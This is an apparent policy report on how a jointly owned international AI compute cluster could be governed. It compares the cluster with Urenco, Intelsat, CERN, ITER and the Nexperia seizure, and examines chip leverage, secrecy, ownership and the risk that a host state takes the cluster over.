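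Pakistan could buy the parts for a centrifuge plant because many European firms could make them, and if one refused an order, a competitor might accept it. No single firm could quietly sell a country everything it needs for an advanced chip factory. Finished chips, however, are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to smugglers. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling.

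### What chip-supplying states could withhold

A consortium that owns only clusters can deny a former member computing time on them and access to its models. But the former member can rent computing time elsewhere and download a slightly older model.

A consortium of states that control the chip supply could deny a country new chips, as well as the machines and memory needed to make its own. None of these has a good substitute. China has spent heavily for years looking for one, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

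Belfield builds on this to propose a Secure Chips Agreement, under which supplier states would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following safety rules. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. Few countries would have to enforce the agreement, since so few make the chips. And because chips go out of date quickly, a country couldn't protect itself for long by hoarding them. A joint AI project could add a similar clause, under which a member that misused the cluster would lose its supply of chips for every purpose, a much harsher penalty than losing its place in the project.

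One of several reasons to doubt that governments could use this power freely is that they don't own the companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between countries where a supplier has its headquarters and countries where it has its plants. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a plant by itself gives a government control. The government would also need export laws that the company can't avoid by shipping from another country.

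Forethought's list of founders also omits Taiwan, though it includes the other four of Belfield's five supplier places. The founders could still withhold memory or chip-printing machines, but controlling the chips themselves would require TSMC's cooperation.

Retaliation is another problem, because a supplier group that cut off a country China wanted to protect might lose some of its own supplies. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and provides more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers. The group's threat to cut off supplies is much more credible against a small member with no such protector.

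The smaller supplier states could also withhold their chipmaking machines and memory chips from the United States. It is unclear whether the Netherlands or South Korea would risk doing so, since both depend on the United States for their defence.

### Intelsat and the arrival of alternatives

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, had the kind of monopoly that a joint AI cluster lacks, but later lost it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat's history as a model for a joint AGI project.

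In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but it chose to share one, mainly to win friends in the Cold War. In 1964 it set up Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Members put in capital and paid for what they used, and in return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

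Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which gave the United States just over 60 percent. The agreement kept new members from diluting that share below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which meant at least some European support. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

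European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology wasn't good enough. With no real alternative, they settled for the best terms they could get in an organisation that the United States dominated.

Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, opened in 1971 and stayed small.

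The American position weakened first. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the United States could have no more than 40 percent of the votes however much it used the system, and COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. Members also got a procedure for setting up separate systems. These changes aren't clear evidence that alternatives had weakened American bargaining power, because the United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate and had expected worse terms.

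Intelsat's later decline is better evidence. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s. Fibre-optic cables took its telephone traffic between fixed points in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to cut them in poor countries too. The United States had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

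Satellites depended on rockets roughly as AI clusters depend on advanced chips, and the United States tried to use its rockets to protect Intelsat. In the early 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a pair of French and German communications satellites, only if they remained experimental and did not compete commercially. The condition worked, but it also helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A group that withholds chips may likewise secure compliance for several years and then face a competitor. Huawei's output suggests that chips are harder to copy than rockets were, so a competitor could take longer to emerge.

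A cluster owned by the Blueprint's bridge powers would face established competitors from the start, as Intelsat would have if it had opened in the 1990s. Its members might stay for the savings or the independence, but the threat of expulsion would do little to stop one of them from misusing the cluster. Forethought's project could start closer to Intelsat's position in 1964, because its founders could shut anyone they expelled out of much of the market. They would keep that leverage only while neither China nor companies outside the project offered anything comparable, and open-weight models already make that doubtful.

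Although Intelsat's smaller members had no alternative, they won one valuable concession, a promise to renegotiate. The United States accepted this because it wanted a quick agreement and needed other countries to build ground stations or allow American ones. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. If so, the allies could ask for better terms at the start than the Europeans did in 1964, and they would be wise to get those terms in writing before American factories can replace theirs.

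## Open science at CERN and ITER, secrecy in AI

Intelsat gave its members free access to the system's technical information, so even a small partner could find out what it was paying for. CERN publishes its results publicly. People who want a shared AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", and part of the appeal is that CERN's members seem to have little to fear from one another. Frontier AI companies are much more secretive than CERN, and a joint AI project would probably have to be secretive too.

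### CERN's two rules

Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available".

CERN's openness rules are much stricter for the laboratory than for its member states. Article III of its convention requires members to help scientists and technical information move between countries, but a government may withhold information if it considers sharing it contrary to its security interests. Britain could therefore belong to CERN while developing a hydrogen bomb.

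Publishing also means giving up control over what readers do with the results. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) discusses CERN's rule alongside a declaration by the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, that its results can serve only peaceful purposes. Neither rule can stop an army from reading the published results.

CERN's openness protects its members partly because so many outsiders see the machine at work. Most of the scientists who use it work for universities elsewhere and go home afterwards. The Large Hadron Collider supplies the same beams to four large experiments, and thousands of physicists plan around its schedule, so anyone who diverted the beam for a secret purpose would have to explain the missing hours to them.

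These projects also have very little worth stealing. A member that broke the rules to get a result early would gain a few months' lead on a paper. Partners can therefore watch the work closely without taking anything valuable, and mixed staff and open exchange depend on this.

CERN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and ITER has almost the same rule. If a more secretive AI cluster adopted this rule, an engineer who told her own government about suspected misuse could be accused of breaking it, so the treaty would have to explicitly allow such reporting.

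### What ITER's partners share

ITER is less open than CERN because its members expect fusion to become an industry, and their companies don't want to give away what they already know. The treaty, reprinted in the US Department of Energy's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, requires the project to publish its scientific results, but only after a reasonable delay that gives inventors time to protect their rights.

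The treaty separates "background" intellectual property, which a member developed before the agreement or outside it, from "generated" property, which comes out of the project. Whoever creates the property owns it, but the other members get licences.

| | For publicly funded fusion research | For commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Created in the project | Free, permanent licence | Licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
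| Brought in and needed for the machine, but not secret | Free, permanent licence | Owner must try to license it or make the component available |
| Trade secrets inside a component | Owner must try to sell a licence or the component | The same |

The ITER Organization may use the trade secrets free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes the database in which agencies and contractors declare what they have brought to the project or invented, so that the others know what they can ask for.

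Members may use the technology they receive only for peaceful purposes. Even so, nobody has to transfer anything that their own export laws forbid.

ITER's intellectual property rules would work badly for a jointly owned AI cluster. If the partners hired a company to train a model, the company's training methods would be background property and could stay secret, but the finished model would be generated property, so every member would get a permanent licence to it. Members also keep their ITER licences after they withdraw. This does little harm when the licence is for a fusion magnet, because the departing member still has to build one, and the free licence covers only public fusion research. With an AI model, the departing member could claim a right to keep the weights and could use them for almost anything. An AI treaty would do better to license only access to the model and end the licence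 when a member leaves.

### Urenco's shared secrets

Consortia can work without openness. Urenco has lasted 55 years with classified technology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) put its share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30 percent.

The countries that founded the joint centrifuge company shared their technology, but only with each other. Under the text published by the UK Government, each country had to let the company use its existing centrifuge technology free of charge, subject to earlier commitments. A panel with one member from each country judged how much each country's technology had contributed to the first joint plant design, and the company paid royalties accordingly. New inventions from the joint research belong to the company.

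The treaty also gives the three countries a common policy on secrecy. A government that receives a classified document may not lower its classification without the consent of the country it came from. Before visiting restricted areas, visitors need a security clearance from their home country, which must also send written accreditation stating the highest classification of material they may see.

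A consortium can last without being open to the public, as Urenco has. It is less clear whether one can protect its members without any openness at all, because Urenco's partners could keep the enrichment method secret and still let inspectors check the uranium. An AI cluster's output is much harder to check, so partners would have to see more of the operator's methods to know what it was doing.

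Urenco's secrecy didn't stop Khan, and it can also keep disputes from being arbitrated. Under Article VIII of the Urenco treaty, a dispute that the governments can't settle goes to arbitration unless one of them objects "on security grounds". If an AI consortium copied this clause, a member accused of running a secret workload could block arbitration by citing the workload's secrecy. The consortium's treaty should instead provide for closed hearings before arbitrators with security clearance.

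### The failed fusion project of 1958

In 1958 CERN considered joining research with obvious commercial and military value. *Fusion Divided* (2024) covers this history, using participants' letters as well as the official minutes.

In the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each studied fusion in secret, mainly to develop hydrogen bombs. In 1958 they released much of their research on controlled fusion, the kind that might run a power station. The papers were embarrassing because they showed that all three countries had come up with very similar machines, none of which could hold the hot plasma steady. Secrecy had kept each country from learning that the others were doing the same work.

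CERN was interested in fusion partly because its new accelerator was nearly finished and its managers were afraid of losing the engineers who had built it. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the accelerator, gathered fusion researchers from several countries. In May 1958 CERN's leaders and Euratom, the new nuclear organisation of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, proposed a joint study group that might recommend a European fusion laboratory.

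The plan reached CERN's council in June, where the member states outside Euratom, led by Britain, blocked it. A week later the council agreed to a weaker version, in which the group would only survey the field and make non-binding recommendations, and Euratom could send observers. The group didn't recommend a joint laboratory. By May 1959 CERN's leaders thought it should keep out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain later built a national fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, with Adams as its first director.

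*Fusion Divided* puts most of the blame on Britain, which was ahead in fusion and didn't want to share expertise that could be useful for weapons or profitable in power stations. Britain also wanted to protect its position as America's nuclear partner. On 3 July, six days after the council's compromise, the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored their nuclear collaboration.

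The British delegates were officially mediating, but one of them admitted privately that others might see their efforts as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted.

There were obstacles besides Britain. The Scandinavians worried that fusion would take money and people from particle physics. Nobody knew which kind of machine to build, so a central laboratory might have been premature even if every government had wanted one. Adams's group carried on as an informal network until about 1964 and held ten meetings. Europe built a joint machine, the Joint European Torus at Culham, only after experiments had become too big for separate national programmes.

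The episode suggests that CERN can be open because its physics has little commercial or military value, which reverses the cause given in the usual account. When CERN came close to a field that had both, its members became secretive and its leaders backed away. One case can't prove this, but it is consistent with Urenco and the trade-secret protections in ITER's treaty. A joint AI project would resemble fusion in 1958 much more than particle physics. High costs may still push governments to cooperate, as they eventually did in fusion, but probably not to publish everything.

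### What AI companies keep secret

Companies can protect an invention with a patent or as a trade secret. A patent usually gives up to 20 years of exclusive rights, but the inventor has to publish how the invention works. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it secret, but it gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

AI companies own patents. Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017 and also patented it. But secrecy usually suits these companies better for training methods, because a company would have trouble proving that a rival was using its patented method inside a closed data centre, and many methods are out of date before a patent office would grant the patent.

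Developers now publish a long document, often called a system card, with most important models. It typically reports how the model did on tests, including tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and how it behaved when testers tried to mislead it. It usually describes the training data only in general terms and leaves out the model's size, the amount of computing used and the details of the training method. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot AI release the model itself, but rarely the data needed to repeat the training.

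*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures this by scoring companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing. The drop overstates how much transparency declined, however. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they hadn't scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

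Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the best of 13 AI companies scored around 75 for transparency and the middle group around 35. If some companies can disclose twice as much as their competitors and stay in business, competition alone doesn't explain why the others are secretive.

The index measures what the public can see, but the partners in a joint project would need to see more. A company could score 75 without revealing anything about what its cluster was doing on a given day.

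### Would public ownership end the secrecy?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. AI companies still give both reasons for withholding such details.

A company that has spent billions on a model has a commercial reason for secrecy, because it doesn't want a competitor to copy its methods within months. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, expects companies to guard their data, model designs and engineering insights even from a public laboratory that wants to study the safety of their models.

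One reason for secrecy is security, since some models are dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, publishing the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws would give it to hackers. Chatham House raises a similar concern about research, because a laboratory might need its own copy of a model to test it properly, and that copy could spread before the tests were finished.

If governments owned the cluster, the commercial reason for secrecy would weaken but not disappear, because they would still want their own industries to benefit. The security reason would be as strong as before, because a stolen model is just as dangerous if a treaty organisation trained it. Early fusion research was secret in all three countries even though governments ran it. Private ownership causes other difficulties, but government ownership wouldn't make the cluster as open as CERN.

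If a government said it couldn't share a training method for security reasons, its partners would also have trouble telling whether that was true or whether it wanted to keep a lead for its companies. It might have both motives, as the British delegates did in 1958. Someone other than the government that benefits should therefore decide what stays secret.

### Designs for a "CERN for AI"

Under the most detailed European design, much of the work would be closed. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution for the EU and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, roughly what Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has cost.

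The design has two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could take part in most lower-tier research. Research with dangerous uses would go to the upper tier, where in-house teams would work at a central site with very little outside help. Full members would have votes and access to upper-tier work, while partial members would pay less and have access only to the lower tier.

The institution would release models according to how dangerous they were. At first it would publish their weights. Once models became too risky to publish, qualified companies could license the weights in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and only answer requests.

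This is a sensible way to handle the security problem, but openness would protect the partners less as the models improved, when they would need that protection most, because more work would move into the upper tier, where few people could see it. Visiting scientists could spend years in the lower tier without learning anything about a secret training run. Licensing would also spread copies of the weights among companies.

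The Centre for Future Generations would have the institution's leadership decide which projects go in the upper tier, so managers could hide a project from most of the people who might object. Urenco's arrangement looks safer because its Joint Committee decides classification questions, and all three governments have to agree.

The design keeps some openness that doesn't require giving away the model. Recommended measures include public safety assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of models' capabilities and goals, including during training. Hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme. A public list of training runs, with their size and purpose, would be a useful addition. A thief would learn very little from it, and an engineer who saw a large unlisted job would know something was wrong.

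Critics of the European Commission want something closer to the original CERN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since described its gigafactories and a set of research grants in similar terms. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European network of AI laboratories called CAIRNE, reply that the Commission is playing with words. They list six things that made CERN succeed:

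- a treaty between governments
- independence from companies and from any single country, with public money only
- a governing body with both scientists and politicians
- stable funding for decades
- one main site
- scientists who come for a time and then take their knowledge home

The gigafactories, which consortia are to run at several sites, fall well short of this standard. The Centre for Future Generations' design would also fail to meet it. The design would take private money, and the Centre rejects a new treaty as too slow. It prefers the EU legal form that got EuroHPC running within ten months of the proposal.

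The list doesn't include open publication. Hoos and Irgens may have overlooked it or taken it for granted, but the omission fits the evidence from Urenco that a consortium can last without publishing openly. The last item is harder to copy. Scientists who take their knowledge home are a benefit at CERN, but scientists leaving a closed AI project would take its training methods with them.

### CERN and Mistral

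An open-science laboratory and a private AI company can still work together if the model is narrow enough. On 15 October 2026 CERN and Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models, signed a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions, so that one model can identify particles, flag unexpected signals and do other work that now takes a chain of specialised programs.

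CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partners want to develop AI capabilities that can serve all physicists and "be shared". They haven't announced who will own the model or whether they will publish its weights. CERN's convention seems to favour publication, though it is debatable whether a trained model counts as a result of its research.

A division like ITER's would suit them. Mistral could keep its general training methods as background property, and the physics model could be open to everyone. Publishing it should be fairly safe because, unlike a general-purpose model, a model that recognises particle tracks is of little use to a spy or a hacker. A joint AI cluster could train open scientific models like this in some of its halls, which would bring foreign scientists into the building. But they would need access to the other halls' records to notice misuse there.

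## State shareholders and private AI firms

Whoever ends up owning CERN and Mistral's physics model may not control it. Owning a cluster or an enrichment plant can mean four things.

1. Title to the machines makes them someone's property, which that person may sell.
2. The right to profit is a claim on what the business earns.
3. The power to direct operations covers what the machines do each day.
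4. A state's legal override lets it overrule everyone else, for example by banning an export, putting the army's orders first or taking the plant.

In a large business, the company usually has title to the machines, its shareholders have a claim on the profits and some votes, and its managers give the instructions. Votes and the power to give instructions matter most for unilateral use. An investor with only a claim on profits can't run a secret workload, but a government may be able to order one even if it owns no shares.

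### Who controls Urenco

Urenco's *Governance* describes how the company divides these powers. Two states and two German utilities hold the shares through three holding companies. A board answerable to those shareholders runs the business. The treaty's Joint Committee handles safeguards, secrecy, exports of technology and enriched uranium, and changes in ownership, but not daily operations. A second committee, which includes France, protects the centrifuge designs at ETC.

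The German government has therefore had a say in every sensitive decision, although it owns no shares in the company. RWE and E.ON together own a third of the shares but have no right to see how the centrifuges work.

In 2013 all of Urenco's owners were ready to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and the German utilities had been looking to sell for over a decade. The Netherlands had preferred to keep its one-third stake but changed its mind that May, partly because a buyer would pay more for the whole company than for part of it. The Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) made the sale conditional on protecting non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel.

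Hibbs and Rengifo examined the danger that new owners from outside the three countries might press for access to the centrifuge designs or for an enrichment plant on their own soil. They concluded that neither was likely, because shareholders don't sit on the committee that guards the designs and all three governments would have to approve a new plant.

The Dutch were more worried because they had already lost one set of designs to Khan. They wanted the treaty governments to be able to approve each shareholder, strip shareholders of their votes, dismiss directors and veto later sales. The other sellers and some interested buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms, and the sale never happened.

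Thirteen years later, a government wants to buy the German third of Urenco. The draft 2027 budget lists the €4 billion for it as money for stakes in energy companies, without naming Urenco, according to an agency report carried by the investors' magazine BÖRSE ONLINE. If the whole sum is for that third, the price implies a value of about €12 billion for the company.

Urenco shows that governments can keep control of a partly private company when a treaty governs it. But its private shareholders were two German utilities that never challenged the governments' authority, and a foreign owner backed by its own government might have been harder to manage. The treaty also restricts only what it mentions, so it does little to stop Britain's plan for submarine fuel.

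### Who owns the AI companies

No treaty governs the companies that build frontier AI. Their founders and boards hold most of the control over them, but often a much smaller share of the profits.

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed on the stock market, so almost anyone can buy shares in them. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths at Meta, because their shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026.

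When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. Later investors have diluted both stakes. The foundation appoints the company's directors, so its control far exceeds its share of the profits. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can choose most of the board. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes or board seat.

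Foreign states have also bought stakes in private AI firms. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic. Such minority stakes give investors a claim on profits but very little control over what a cluster does.

Even the United States can be a passive shareholder. In August 2025 it took a stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel without asking for a board seat. Its legal powers over AI companies in which it owns no shares are much greater than the powers it gets from its Intel stake.

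### What the companies owe governments

Some of the companies' duties are legally binding. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law gives outsiders a vote on what a cluster runs day to day.

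The newest federal arrangement is the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The standards include independent audits and protection against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Donald Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

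The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable that the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
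| 31 January 2027 | Put basic internal rules for those safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no set deadline. They will also work for the company they audit, whereas partners in a joint cluster would want an auditor who reported to all of them.

The accord also lacks the signatures of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing. It therefore covers Anthropic, which uses the New Carlisle site, but not Amazon, which owns it. A treaty for a shared cluster would have to cover the site's owner too, because whoever controls access to the building can copy what is stored there.

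### Contracting the firms

Under Forethought's design, the project would hire AI companies and own the models they developed. Handing the intellectual property to a company would count as a major decision, so the United States would normally need other members' votes to do it. The hired companies could buy non-voting shares, which would let them profit from the project without having a formal say in how it is run.

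Forethought compares this arrangement with regulated private enterprise. It thinks the arrangement would be more secure and more likely to lead to a monopoly on AGI, which would give more time to deal with the dangers. But it also thinks concentrated power could be abused and innovation could be slower.

The more serious weakness is that the governments would own a machine that only the contractor understood. If they began to distrust the company halfway through a training run, they could cancel the contract, but a replacement would need months to learn the code, and rivals outside the project would keep going. Knowing this, the company could ignore many of their complaints. Intelsat's members waited about fifteen years to end American control of its management. The remedy is to put the governments' own engineers on the team from the first day, but companies may resist this because those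 engineers could take the methods home.

### Spreading the shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development with companies and selling their shares worldwide. People, pension funds and governments could buy them, including governments that the host country regards as rivals. There might be a limit of, say, 20 percent for any one country. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

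Bostrom argues that property law already exists and people mostly trust it, while a treaty organisation for AGI would be new and slow to set up. Shareholders also have a financial reason to defend the company. If senators, generals and foreign princes all own shares, a government that wants to confiscate the company will meet resistance at home as well as abroad. Oil and mining companies use the same strategy in risky countries when they invite prominent local families to invest alongside them.

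Shares needn't carry equal votes. In Bostrom's example, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Imagine that a company issues 80 A shares, 19 B shares and a single C share, all with the same claim on profits. The votes are

80 × 1 + 19 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,270

and the C share has 79 percent of them. The model could therefore spread the money very widely and still leave one party in charge. It could also do something more useful here, which is to divide the C shares among several governments and require them to agree, as at Urenco, while private investors pay for the chips.

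Bostrom also uses the Gini index to compare worldwide share ownership with ownership of a purely American state project. On this index, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's people, owned the project in equal parts, the index would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference isn't large, and it concerns wealth, since a Korean pensioner with ten shares gets a dividend but doesn't learn what the cluster is doing.

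Foreign governments worry about losing control in a takeover, but property law mostly offers them money. The American constitution requires fair compensation when the state takes property, but money would do little to reassure a country whose neighbour had just acquired the best model in the world. The state would also be more tempted to take the company as its value grew. Bostrom admits that AGI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for other people's lost jobs.

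The host government can reduce the power of foreign shareholders without confiscating their shares. In the United States, officials who review foreign investment can cap a foreign stake, remove its voting rights or restrict the information its owner receives. Bostrom also expects that fast AI progress would require unusually close contact between the company and the government, possibly with officials stationed inside the company. Those officials would work for the host government, so it would learn much more about the company than the other shareholders would.

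### Replacing the firms

A public body could instead employ the researchers and run the machines itself, as MAGIC proposed. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what such a body might need if the American government set one up alone, without arguing that it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what an AI system may do. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

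An emergency channel would carry dangerous findings directly to top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the precedent of CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A joint body could copy both ideas, with a treaty in place of Congress and warnings sent to every member simultaneously.

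Replacing the company with a public laboratory would remove one party that might misuse its power, but it would also remove a possible check on the government. A company can refuse an improper order, go to court and complain to the newspapers, whereas the director of a public laboratory must usually obey a minister. Bostrom makes a related point in favour of companies, that power is safer when a firm and a government each have some of it. A joint body would be less exposed to improper orders than a national one, provided its director answered to all the members and not mainly to the host country.

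A jointly owned AI project would also have to start from scratch. As of 2025, Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by an international organisation, or openly run by a state. The people such a project would most obviously recruit work for the companies it would replace.

| | Has title to the machines | Gets the profit | Directs operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | The company | Two states and two utilities | Managers, under a board |
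| Contracting | The joint project | Member states and other investors | The hired company |
| Spreading the shares | The company | Shareholders worldwide | Managers, under a board |
| Public body | The body | The members, if there is any | Public officials |

The table leaves out the state's override, because in every row the host has one.

### What happened at Nexperia

The Netherlands used such a power on 30 September 2025 over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and production to China. He invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse the company's important decisions for a year.

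The state didn't buy shares or take over operations, and production was supposed to continue as usual. In early October an Amsterdam court went further at the request of Nexperia's own managers. It suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an outside administrator, so Wingtech lost its votes but kept its claim on the profits.

China also had an override, because a factory in Dongguan finished about 70 percent of Nexperia's products. On 4 October, Beijing banned the export of those products. Within weeks carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's European side then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit began to act on its own.

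Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and called this a gesture of goodwill after China began allowing exports again. The court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company, so Wingtech still had not regained control.

The Dutch government could lawfully take charge of the Chinese-owned firm Nexperia overnight, but it couldn't control the firm's operations in China. It backed down partly because the Dutch and Chinese operations depended on each other. Without the Dongguan plant, Nexperia had wafers that it couldn't easily turn into finished products. An AI company that lost its foreign data centres would have less computing power but could still run its model at home, so its home government would have less reason to back down.

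### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

The American law most often mentioned is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under it, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and can direct scarce materials, services and facilities toward national defence, but the government has to pay.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might use the act to effectively take over AI companies without any change in ownership. It could force companies to work on its project and claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

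The dispute is partly about what the government can make a company produce. The act's regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. A cloud company clearly supplies chip rentals if it already rents those chips to others. If a model refuses certain tasks and the government orders a version that doesn't, it is less clear whether that version is the same product or a new one.

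In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued over that, so the case didn't test how far the act reaches.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the US steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that his general powers as president didn't allow this, and the companies got their mills back. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse the next year. Eight weeks is quick for a court, but if a government seized an AI cluster, a ruling that took as long could return the building without recovering copies of the model.

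### The three designs under a takeover

Contracting looks the most exposed to a quiet takeover. The host could order the contractor to run the host's jobs first, perhaps forbidding it to tell anyone, without changing the treaty or the governments' shares. Outsiders couldn't distinguish these jobs from any others. The founding treaty could exempt the cluster from such orders and require the operator to report any it received to all the partners within a day. In American courts, though, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty.

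Spreading the shares would give the host country more to lose from an open seizure, particularly if powerful people there had invested. Nexperia had no such defenders in The Hague because its owner was in China. Bostrom would also put data centres and copies of the weights abroad, so that other governments could seize those in return. Each side would then have a working model, so foreigners wouldn't be locked out, but the host could still misuse its own copy.

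A public body created by treaty has the best legal position of the three. CERN's premises are inviolable, so Swiss officials may not enter without the director-general's consent, and a joint AI laboratory could ask for the same protection. In the United States, such immunity can rest on a 1945 law that lets the president withdraw it by executive order, so the partners should insist on having it in the treaty itself. The host could still send in soldiers, but it would have to break the treaty openly, and its partners would know that day. They might not if the host had instead sent an order to a company's lawyers.

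## When one partner gains by breaking away

A host country that sent soldiers into a treaty organisation's cluster would lose its partners' money, engineers and goodwill. Whether those losses would deter it depends on what it stood to gain.

### What a partner gives up

Suppose a partner receives a share s of the project's joint value V every year. Outside the project it could get U a year. It counts a benefit that arrives one year later at only d times its full value, where d lies between 0 and 1. If it seizes the project, it makes a one-time gain W and then has to live on U. So

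value of staying = sV + d·sV + d²·sV + … = sV/(1 − d)

value of seizing = W + U/(1 − d)

and seizure pays if

W > (sV − U)/(1 − d)

If s = 0.25, V = 100, U = 10 and d = 0.9, the partner gets 25 a year inside the project and 10 outside, so membership is worth 15 a year. At d = 0.9, an endless yearly benefit is worth ten times one year's amount, so the threshold is 150. The partner would have to leave with one and a half times what the whole project produces in a year. If the others also impose sanctions that reduce U from 10 to 5, the threshold rises to 200.

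The formula shows which quantities matter, but it leaves out a good deal. Ministers disagree with one another, and a government may keep its word on AI because it wants others to trust it on trade or defence.

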